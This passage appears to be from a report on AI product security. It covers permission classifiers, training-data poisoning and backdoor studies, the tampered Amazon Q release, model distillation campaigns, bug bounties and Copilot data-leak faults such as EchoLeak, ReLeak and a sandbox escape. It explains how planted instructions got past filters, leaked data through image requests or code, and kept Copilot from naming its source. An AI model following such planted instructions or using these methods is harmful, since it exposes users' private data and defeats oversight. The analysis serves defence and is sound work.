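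A product can also ask the user to approve a whole plan. People seem to take this more seriously, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. However, the user approves the plan before the agent reads the attacker's email, so they can't see whether the email will change what the agent does. The approval therefore protects them only if the software holds the agent to the plan, as CaMeL does.

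Another method is to approve actions automatically inside an isolated machine and ask the user only when the agent tries to reach outside it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this limits the possible damage, but only if the isolation is configured correctly. The paper favours asking only about risky actions and said in May 2026 that no commercial product did so. That is no longer true, and may not have been true then. Google's Action Safety Agent works this way, and in August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

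Auto mode normally blocks a risky action and lets Claude look for another way. The user has to approve actions again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic says the classifier that makes these decisions is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. This defence is still probabilistic, because the classifier first has to recognise what the command does. It initially missed 12% of attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

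Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with no permission checks, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. These reviewers may do better than the paid testers if such requests are rare and the prompt clearly shows what will change.

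## Protecting training data and preventing copying of the model

The restrictions on a running assistant are designed for the model the company meant to ship. An attacker can change the product before those restrictions apply by tampering with the training data or the files in a release. Others copy the model or use it through someone else's account.

### What happened to Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within hours it was posting racist messages. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they had written, and part of the attack relied on this. Such repetition isn't poisoning, because the model learns nothing from it. Tay also began producing offensive messages of its own, which fits the definition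 of poisoning better, but outsiders can't tell how many messages there were of each kind.

Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). It promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Five days after the apology, it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and Tay posted about drugs. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion. This made it harder to provoke, but users complained that it shut down harmless conversations that touched on those subjects.

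### Controls on training data

A provenance record lists where each item of training data came from, when the company collected it and who has changed it since. It usually includes a hash, a short string computed from the item's contents that changes if anyone alters even one character. A company that buys a list of web pages can use the hashes to check that the pages still contain what the seller saw. If a supplier turns out to be compromised, the company can find all the data from that supplier and every model trained on it. However, the record can't show whether the original content was trustworthy, and removing an item's influence from a finished model usually means training the model again.

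Screening removes items that look wrong, such as gibberish or thousands of near-identical pages. Nelson and colleagues, who showed how to ruin the SpamBayes filter, also proposed training the filter with and without each email, and rejecting the email if it made the filter noticeably worse on mail already labeled as spam or legitimate. This worked against attacks that did broad damage, but failed against attacks meant to block one particular future message, because those hardly affected the mail used for the check.

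Retraining a large language model to test each document would take too much computation, so developers have to use simpler checks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of examples), reports that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned data. Wrongly removing a document does much less harm here than wrongly blocking a live email, since a few documents matter little among billions. But the filter may mainly remove text in dialects, slang and small languages by misclassifying it as low quality.

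Products that learn from users need limits on how much any one user can influence their training. Bursztein, who described the false "not spam" reports at Gmail, recommends sampling the data so that no small group of users or network addresses supplies much of it. If 1,000 accounts each reported 500 of their own messages as "not spam", a limit of five reports per account would reduce the false reports from 500,000 to 5,000. It would also discard most of the reports from a conscientious user who corrects fifty mistakes. Waiting before learning from feedback gives staff time to notice a campaign of false reports, but a spam filter that waits a week will be out of date because spam campaigns can change hourly.

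The last check comes before a retrained model replaces the old one. Bursztein suggests a set of hand-checked examples that every new model must classify correctly, and a trial in which the new model classifies live traffic while the old one is still the one in use. If the new model accepts far more mail from one group of senders than the old one does, the company can investigate and keep the old version. Every update has to wait for the trial to finish. The trial also catches only changes that show up in ordinary traffic, which an attacker who plants a backdoor tries to avoid causing.

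### How few documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text a backdoor requires. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text. They wanted each model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

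The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the study's length. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

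The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could take over a commercial assistant. Gibberish output is a nuisance, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviour or larger models. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the company's screening first, and pages of random text would be among the easiest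 to reject.

A company can use the result to work out how effective its screening has to be. If a filter removes a share c of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 1 / (1 − c) times as many to leave the same number. A filter that catches 95% would force the attacker to plant 5,000 documents instead of 250. A program could still write that many, though 5,000 related pages are easier to notice. Spot checks would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents at this scale. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model would have been trained on about 155 million of them, and a reviewer who sampled 3,000 would have roughly a one in 200 chance of seeing a poisoned one.

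Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning could plant a more dangerous behaviour that would survive later training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typed commands. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Both rates were lower for smaller models.

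Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they scored about the same as clean ones on tests of ability. They would therefore have passed a trial against the previous version. Some of the most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, which is harder to screen out than gibberish. But the attacker needed far more poison than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. A share of 0.1% was about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as many. At a share of 0.0005%, close to the amount in the earlier study, the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time.

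Later training sometimes disables a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same public collection, and their backdoor barely changed. One likely reason is that those preferences are largely about refusing harmful requests. Training on them directly counteracts a backdoor that switches refusals off, but has little to do with one that changes which command an agent types. A company therefore can't rely on general safety training to remove a backdoor it doesn't know about.

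One advantage for defenders, as Anthropic points out, is that the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, so the company can inspect the data and the model for as long as it likes.

### Model files and add-ons

Many companies download a model instead of training one. The file should contain little more than the model's parameters, but some formats can also carry code. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, stores a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and those steps can include running a program. Opening the file can therefore start an attacker's code. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and labels, which prevents this attack, but the parameters themselves can still contain a backdoor.

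Companies scan files in the older formats for known malware and for commands a model doesn't need. Scanners miss well-disguised code and flag some harmless models that need unusual code to load. A publisher can also sign a file by encrypting its hash with a secret key. The customer's software checks that the file came from that publisher and that nobody has altered it since. Cautious companies open new files on an isolated machine and let staff install only from an approved internal collection, so their engineers have to wait for models that competitors are already using.

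An add-on can carry instructions as well as code. An assistant reads a description of each tool to know when to use it, and an instruction planted in that description can work like one planted in an email. The add-on's maker can also change the description after a customer has approved it. A customer can guard against this by approving one exact version and reviewing each update, but this also delays security fixes. Project folders can be dangerous too. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud division, describes a flaw in the software behind its Q coding assistant. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's settings files could run automatically.

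A year earlier, somebody had tampered with Amazon's own release of the Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the tampering to an overly permissive GitHub access token in the extension's build configuration. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code. Amazon's release process automatically included the malicious code in version 1.84.0, which went out to customers. According to 404 Media, the code was meant to instruct the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

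The code didn't run because it contained a syntax error. Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew the release and told customers to move to version 1.85.0. In its first notice, on 23 July, AWS reported only an attempted "potentially unapproved code modification" and said that no end users were affected. Two days later, it acknowledged that the code had been distributed. BeyondMachines reports that the incident became widely known after the attacker contacted 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater".

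A signature wouldn't have protected these customers, since Amazon itself published the tampered version. A malware scanner might have missed it too, because the request to delete files was written in ordinary English. Narrower permissions on the token would have dealt with the cause. So would having a person approve every change before release, though this would have slowed each release a little.

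### How model extraction works

Tramèr and colleagues solved equations to recover the exact parameters of simple models. A language model has far too many parameters for that, so an attacker copies its behaviour instead.

1. The attacker chooses a valuable ability, such as fixing software, and writes or collects thousands of tasks that call for it.
2. The attacker opens many accounts, or buys access from a reseller, and sends the tasks to the target model.
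3. A program discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. The attacker trains another model, the student, on the answers that remain.
5. The attacker may also have the target grade the student's own attempts, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

In step 4, for a task x with an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

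−Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the target wrote. A written-out chain of reasoning is worth more to the attacker than a bare answer, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. None of this requires a break-in, and companies do the same with their own models to make cheaper versions.

Account checks are meant to make it difficult for attackers to open the accounts they use to collect a model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes attackers exploited most. Rate limits raise the number of accounts an attacker needs. Contract terms forbid training a rival model on the answers, which gives the company grounds to close accounts or sue, but these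 terms are of little use against someone the company can't identify.

Companies also look for accounts that act together. One request for a careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variants from hundreds of accounts look suspicious, especially if the accounts share payment methods or take turns sending requests. Anthropic passes technical indicators of such activity to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, which may help them recognise an attacker who moves to another service.

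Finally, companies hide their models' detailed reasoning. Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. Attackers can still ask the model to write a substitute. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy that ability in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not name a company behind this attack, but attributed such attempts in general to private companies around the world and to researchers.

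On the same day, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee in a memo that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* also quotes OpenAI's claim that Chinese companies had moved from copying reasoning to multi-stage pipelines that generate and clean data. The published extracts describe methods but give no volumes.

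Anthropic has given by far the most figures. It accused three Chinese companies on 23 February and seven in September. The later figures here come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
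| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June and July | Over 3.4 million |

The first three campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500, all of which sent the same fixed instruction to expose Claude's reasoning. Anthropic used that shared instruction to tie the accounts to a single effort, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). At the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account averaged about 860. A company whose programmers use Claude all day could easily send that many, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have blocked legitimate customers.

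Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model. Some of the exchanges Anthropic saw contained sensitive information from individuals and large companies, who probably did not know where it had gone.

The totals were much higher in September than in February, despite the defences Anthropic announced in between. Attackers may have become more active, or Anthropic may have become better at counting them. The defences seem to have worked in one case: Infobae reports that Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Some copying bypasses these controls. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing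 logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

### Replies and outside checks

DeepSeek didn't immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's memo. In February, TechInformed found no public response from any of the three companies Anthropic had accused. Alibaba didn't respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June, when Anthropic first accused it in a letter. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to hold China back and noted that distillation is common across the industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list in September. China has publicly rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware.

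Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it identified the companies in its first report from network addresses, account details and, in some cases, confirmation by industry partners. It says Moonshot's account data matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans. Readers can look up the profiles and plans, but not the account data or traffic. Publishing the logs would expose customers and show attackers how to avoid detection, but the accused companies can't easily rebut evidence they haven't seen.

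The totals may also include traffic unrelated to copying. Many of the accounts belonged to resellers, and Anthropic says one of these networks deliberately mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the two.

The best outside support is a September advisory in which the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accuse six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024, according to Exame. Five of the six are also among Anthropic's seven. But the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own data, and the US government regards China as a rival.

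Nobody has measured how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial", but the company could not give a precise figure. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and uses the campaigns to argue for those limits in its February post, which is a reason to be cautious about how important the campaigns were. There is much better evidence that large, disguised campaigns took place than that they explain the quality of Chinese models.

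### Stolen accounts

Some resellers use real customers' accounts instead of opening false ones. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in Virginia over a scheme to sell access to its Azure OpenAI service. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' credentials that had leaked publicly, used them to enter the accounts, and then sold access along with instructions for producing banned content such as sexual images of celebrities.

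The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the seizure had led some members to blame each other. These are allegations by Microsoft, the plaintiff. A seizure can disrupt a group abroad even if none of its members appears in court, but it comes after the customers' accounts have been misused.

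Identity checks don't catch an attacker who uses a stolen key, because the account belongs to a genuine customer. A provider can search public code for leaked keys and cancel them, issue keys that expire, accept a key only from the customer's own network, or cap the spending on each key. Each of these measures can break a working product, for example when a key expires over a weekend or a shop reaches its cap on its busiest day.

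### What honest customers lose

Identity checks take time and keep out students and small firms that lack the right documents. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, whatever the intended use. Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for developers to see why an answer went wrong. Detecting coordinated accounts means analysing what customers send, which some will dislike.

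Detectors can also harm honest customers by wrongly flagging them. As with email filters, many of the alarms are false when attackers are rare. If 3,500 of a provider's million accounts were fraudulent, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest would close 3,150 fraudulent accounts and nearly 5,000 honest ones. Google says its defences can make a copied model worse, and Anthropic is developing some that it says won't affect legitimate customers. In describing these defences, neither company says how often honest users are flagged or get worse answers.

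Critics also object that the companies call ordinary use theft. Fortune (2026) questioned where distillation attacks end and standard industry practice begins. Computer Weekly pointed out that the firms making the accusations have faced wide criticism for training on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and other models to generate early training data for its own model. Kimi's parameters are openly available, though, so that use didn't require false accounts.

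The objection is weak when a company runs thousands of accounts under false names, but stronger when the provider relies mainly on what the prompts look like. A university team that sent Gemini 100,000 questions to compare its reasoning in Hindi and English might resemble the campaign Google described. Providers could reduce that risk by basing penalties on conduct, such as using false identities or evading limits, and by having a person review appeals before they permanently close an account.

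## Handling reports, incidents and repairs

Companies often learn from outsiders that their defences have failed. Security firms, for example, reported all the Microsoft 365 Copilot faults described below. After a report, a company reproduces the fault, judges how serious it is, limits the damage, repairs the fault, looks for similar ones and tells the people affected. Software makers developed this routine for ordinary vulnerabilities, and every step is harder when the product relies on a machine learning model.

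### From a report to a repair

Suppose a researcher tells the maker of an email assistant that a planted email made it send a confidential figure to an outside server. An engineer first tries to reproduce this. The right input triggers most ordinary bugs every time, but a planted email may work only once in 20 tries, because the model chooses its words partly at random. An engineer who tried such an email ten times would see no success about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and might close a genuine report. If each try works with probability p, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes

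n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

tries, or roughly 3/p. That is 59 tries when p is 5% and 299 when it is 1%. The engineer needs the same numbers again after the repair, since 59 failures in a row show only that the rate is probably below 5%. The fault may also disappear when the supplier updates the model, and return with the next update, without anyone having repaired it.

OpenAI opened a bounty programme for safety faults in March 2026. A planted instruction has to work at least half the time to qualify. This rule saves OpenAI's engineers a lot of work, but it excludes a method that works 5% of the time, which would still succeed against about 50 people if an attacker emailed 1,000.

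The company then judges how severe the fault is. Researchers usually demonstrate one theft with invented data, so the company has to work out what else the fault could expose. With an assistant, that depends on the victim's permissions. The same planted email might expose only routine messages in a trainee's mailbox but a planned merger in the finance director's.

Containing an attack is easier when a company runs the assistant on its own servers, because it can switch off a feature for everyone at once without waiting for customers to install an update. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* is one of several Copilot notices that list customer action as "Not required". But switching off the feature doesn't remove text the attacker has already planted. The security firm Varonis found a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, which it called CoSnitch,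 that let a web page plant instructions in the assistant's permanent memory. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, these instructions survived the usual remedies for a hijacked account, which are changing the password and ending all sessions. A company therefore has to find and clean any memories, mailboxes and shared files that may hold the attacker's text.

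To find out who was affected, investigators need records of what users asked, what the assistant read and what it sent. These records contain users' private emails and documents. A company that deletes them after 30 days can't investigate a fault reported three months later, but keeping them for a year leaves it with more private data to protect. Investigators can read less of this data by having a program search for known signs of the attack, such as a particular outside address, but the program will miss attacks that used a different address.

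Retraining a model to fix a fault can change how it handles unrelated tasks, so this kind of repair needs more testing than a change to the surrounding software, which leaves the model's behaviour the same.

Engineers then look for variants. Microsoft says it addresses the general class of a reported issue as well as the issue itself. For ordinary code, engineers can search the rest of the program for the same mistake. For an attack through a planted email, they have to generate and test new wordings, and list every other way the assistant could send data out.

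Finally, the company discloses the fault. Researchers usually keep the details private until the repair is ready, but one company's repair doesn't protect its competitors' customers. TechRadar noted that the technique behind CoSnitch might affect other AI models. A company that publishes quickly risks getting the facts wrong, as AWS did when it first reported that the tampering with its Q extension had affected no end users.

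### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays outside researchers for reporting faults, which gives them a reason to go through this process rather than publish at once. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no reporting channel, not even an unpaid one, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks in their policies.

The five large companies compared here all have programmes that cover AI products. They revise the terms often, so the table gives the announcement date for each.

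| Company and date of terms | What it pays for | What it leaves out | Advertised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Copilot programme, February 2025 | Faults in consumer Copilot products with a security effect, such as data theft | Injections that affect only the attacker's own session | Up to $30,000 |
| Google, AI programme, October 2025 | Unwanted actions, data theft, theft of a model | Jailbreaks and other problems with content | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
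| OpenAI, security programme, March 2025 | Ordinary security faults in its products and systems | Jailbreaks and other model safety problems | Up to $100,000 |
| OpenAI, safety programme, March 2026 | Planted instructions that hijack an agent, and similar abuse | General jailbreaks | Varies with severity |
| Anthropic, model safety programme, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks that get past its weapons safeguards | Jailbreaks that work on only a few questions | Up to $25,000 |
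| Amazon, Nova programme, November 2025 | Jailbreaks, injections and help with weapons, in its Nova models | Reports from researchers it hasn't invited | $200 to $25,000 |

In December 2025 Microsoft also made reports of critical faults in any of its online services eligible for payment, even if the faulty code came from another company. This helps with AI products, which often combine software from several companies.

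Google and OpenAI exclude plain jailbreaks from these programmes, while Anthropic and Amazon pay for some under narrow conditions. OpenAI has run separate contests for jailbreaks it considers especially dangerous. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT to answer ten questions about biological and chemical threats.

OpenAI's reason for the general exclusion is that model safety problems are not separate bugs that an engineer can fix one at a time. Google argues that it needs to study such problems across many reports. It prefers users to report them with the product's feedback button, which also records the model version and the conversation. Cost is presumably another reason, because anyone can produce a new jailbreak by rewording an old one, and a company that paid $500 for each could spend a great deal without making the model safer.

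Researchers object that companies also use the exclusions to dismiss serious faults. In 2025 the security firm FireTail showed that Gemini would follow instructions written in invisible characters, for example in a calendar invitation. Google declined to treat this as a security bug, saying that an attacker would have to deceive the user. Anthropic similarly told the researcher who hijacked Claude Code that the product was working as designed. Both companies may have applied their rules correctly, but they left users with a known weakness.

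Another complaint is that testing can get a researcher banned. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies' terms of use discourage independent testing by forbidding many methods testers need. It asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith. Bounty programmes usually make some such promise, but only for research within their scope, so it may not protect a researcher who studies an excluded fault.

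The companies' reasons for the exclusion are convincing for ordinary jailbreaks but weaker for indirect injections, where it can delay useful reports. A researcher who finds an email that gets past the filter but can't yet steal data with it may earn nothing for reporting it, so it makes sense to wait and look for a way to do so. The company then learns about the gap in its filter only after somebody has built a complete attack.

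### Three sets of faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of a security firm, reported to Microsoft an attack on Copilot that became known as EchoLeak. The attacker sent an employee an email and waited until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message. Copilot could then leak anything it had collected for its answer, including files and earlier conversations. The attack was zero-click, meaning the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link.

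*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the defences the email had to get past. Microsoft's injection classifier missed it because the instructions seemed to address a human reader and never mentioned an AI. The software that removed outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise every way of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other sites. A request for an image could therefore carry the stolen data through that service to the attacker.

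Microsoft finished the repair in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), calls the attack the first real-world zero-click exploit of its kind in a production system in its full title. But Willison described the theft itself as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia reports that no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed nobody had been affected.

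In February 2026 researchers at Rubrik, a data security company, reported a different kind of fault. Copilot can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no internet access. In Rubrik's demonstration, the victim uploaded an ordinary-looking document whose hidden instructions got Copilot to break out of the sandbox and open a two-way connection to the attacker. The attacker could then ask the victim's Copilot for passwords or meeting summaries. The victim saw only a harmless answer about the document.

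The sandbox couldn't reach the internet, but the cloud machine underneath it could. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* reports that Rubrik's Ori Lahav blamed an attack surface that was larger than the product needed. Microsoft finished fixing the fault on its servers in April and paid a $48,000 reward. This exceeds the Copilot programme's advertised maximum, possibly because Microsoft filed the fault under its Azure cloud service, which offers higher rewards.

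The Aim Labs researchers, by then working for the network security company Cato Networks, returned to Copilot that summer, using AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes the three ways they found for a planted email to send data out. Each could work without the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which also gives the repair dates.

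| Fault | Reported | Repaired | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | An image request passed on by Microsoft Teams |
| Rubrik's finding | February 2026 | April 2026 | Code that escaped from the sandbox |
| ReLeak, code route | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Code that got round the sandbox's network restrictions |
| ReLeak, document route | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | An address in a generated file, which Microsoft's own systems opened |
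| ReLeak, image route | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | An image request passed on by Bing |

Punto Informatico gives only a range of dates for when the three ReLeak routes were reported. Microsoft therefore took between 28 and 50 days to repair the code route, and between 83 and 109 days to repair the other two.

There is no known case of anyone using ReLeak to steal data. Cato said it was not aware of any affected customers, but it can't search Microsoft's logs. For EchoLeak, the assurance came from Microsoft, which can search them, but outsiders can't check how thorough its search was. Victims would hardly have noticed the attack, partly because the EchoLeak email could tell Copilot not to mention it as a source.

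Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI products, so its judgement calls for caution, but the record partly supports it. Microsoft had said in July 2025 that it was continually updating its injection filter, but ReLeak's emails still got past it. A data leak through the code sandbox turned up a few months after the Rubrik repair, although Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

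The image route is the clearest case of a fault returning. EchoLeak relied on an approved Microsoft service that forwarded requests. The list of approved addresses that Ravia published in 2025 also included Bing. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that in June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a one-click attack that used Bing to forward the stolen data. Within about ten weeks, the ReLeak researchers reported another leak through Bing. The technical faults in Bing may have differed each time, but a search for variants after EchoLeak should have covered every approved service that fetches content from elsewhere.

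In Microsoft's defence, each new ability Copilot had gained was a possible route for data to leak, and two of the three ReLeak routes used features that create files or run code. The researchers also had better tools than in 2025, since their agents could test far more prompts than people could. A rise in reported faults can result from a more thorough search as well as from a less safe product.

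### Four ways to repair the same fault

After a report like ReLeak, a company can block the route the researcher used, block all routes of that kind, update the filter that missed the email, or retrain the model to ignore such emails.

| Repair | Speed | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one route | Days for an easy case; four to 16 weeks for ReLeak's three | Usually few | Lasts until somebody finds another route |
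| Block the whole class | Quick if the company removes a feature, slow if it redesigns one | Users may lose something useful | Lasts as long as nobody adds an exception |
| Update the filter | Hours or days | More false positives | Lasts until an attacker finds new wording |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Hard to predict, and may appear in unrelated tasks | Helps against some new wordings, but the next model needs testing again |

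The speeds for the last two are rough estimates, since companies rarely publish them. The times for ReLeak include any time Microsoft spent reproducing the reports and deciding what to do.

A small formula shows why the choice matters. Suppose a planted email gets past the filter and the model with probability p, and each of m routes out of the product works with probability r, independently of the others. The attacker succeeds with probability

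p × (1 − (1 − r)^m)

If r is 90% and there are three routes, the part in brackets is 99.9%. Blocking one route lowers it only to 99%, blocking two lowers it to 90%, and blocking all three lowers it to zero. A better filter or a retrained model reduces p instead. Halving p immediately halves the attacker's chances, however many routes are open, but these fixes never reduce them to zero.

By this reasoning, the 17 September repair gave Copilot's customers little protection by itself, because the other two routes stayed open for about eight more weeks. Microsoft was still right to release it early, but might also have reduced the risk by temporarily removing images from Copilot's answers or links from generated files, though customers who relied on either would have complained.

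In 2025, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, disabled images in Copilot Chat in response to an attack called CamoLeak, according to VPN Central's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*. The attack hid instructions in content that Copilot Chat read, and used images to send private code out through GitHub's own image service. Disabling images blocks every variant that uses them, including those nobody has thought of. It also prevents users from seeing diagrams in answers, which matters less to programmers than it would to people who make slides.

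Even disabling images blocks only one class of attack. Legit Security, which discovered CamoLeak, describes in its report *CamoLeak* an earlier version in which the victim had to click a link, and disabling images does not stop that. A company has to decide how broadly to define the class it blocks. The Copilot series shows that "images from this server" is too narrow, while "anything that causes a request to an outside address" would cover all three ReLeak routes but would also rule out web searches.

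Filter updates are most useful in the first few days, when attackers may copy a published example word for word. They are a poor permanent repair, because a filter strict enough to stop every email like EchoLeak's would also flag real instructions from the personnel department.

Retraining, as in OpenAI's loop for Atlas, makes sense when a company has collected many successful attacks, but it is too slow and unpredictable a response to a single report. A company that must act this week would do better to update the filter and disable the route the attack used, then use the extra time to redesign the feature so that the whole class of attack stops working. It can save the attack for the next round of training.

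### Numbers and scores

Other companies can learn from a repair only if they hear about it. The main system for sharing this information is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue run by MITRE that gives each vulnerability a number, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. The number lets researchers, customers and journalists be sure they are discussing the same fault.

MITRE launched the CVE catalogue of software faults in 1999 with US government funding, when customers ran most software on their own computers and had to install repairs themselves. Microsoft has chosen to give CVE numbers to serious faults in its cloud services too, including Copilot, which customers can't update. It published three Copilot faults under this policy on one day in May 2026, according to Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026). Customers can at least see how often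 such faults occur and ask whether their data was at risk.

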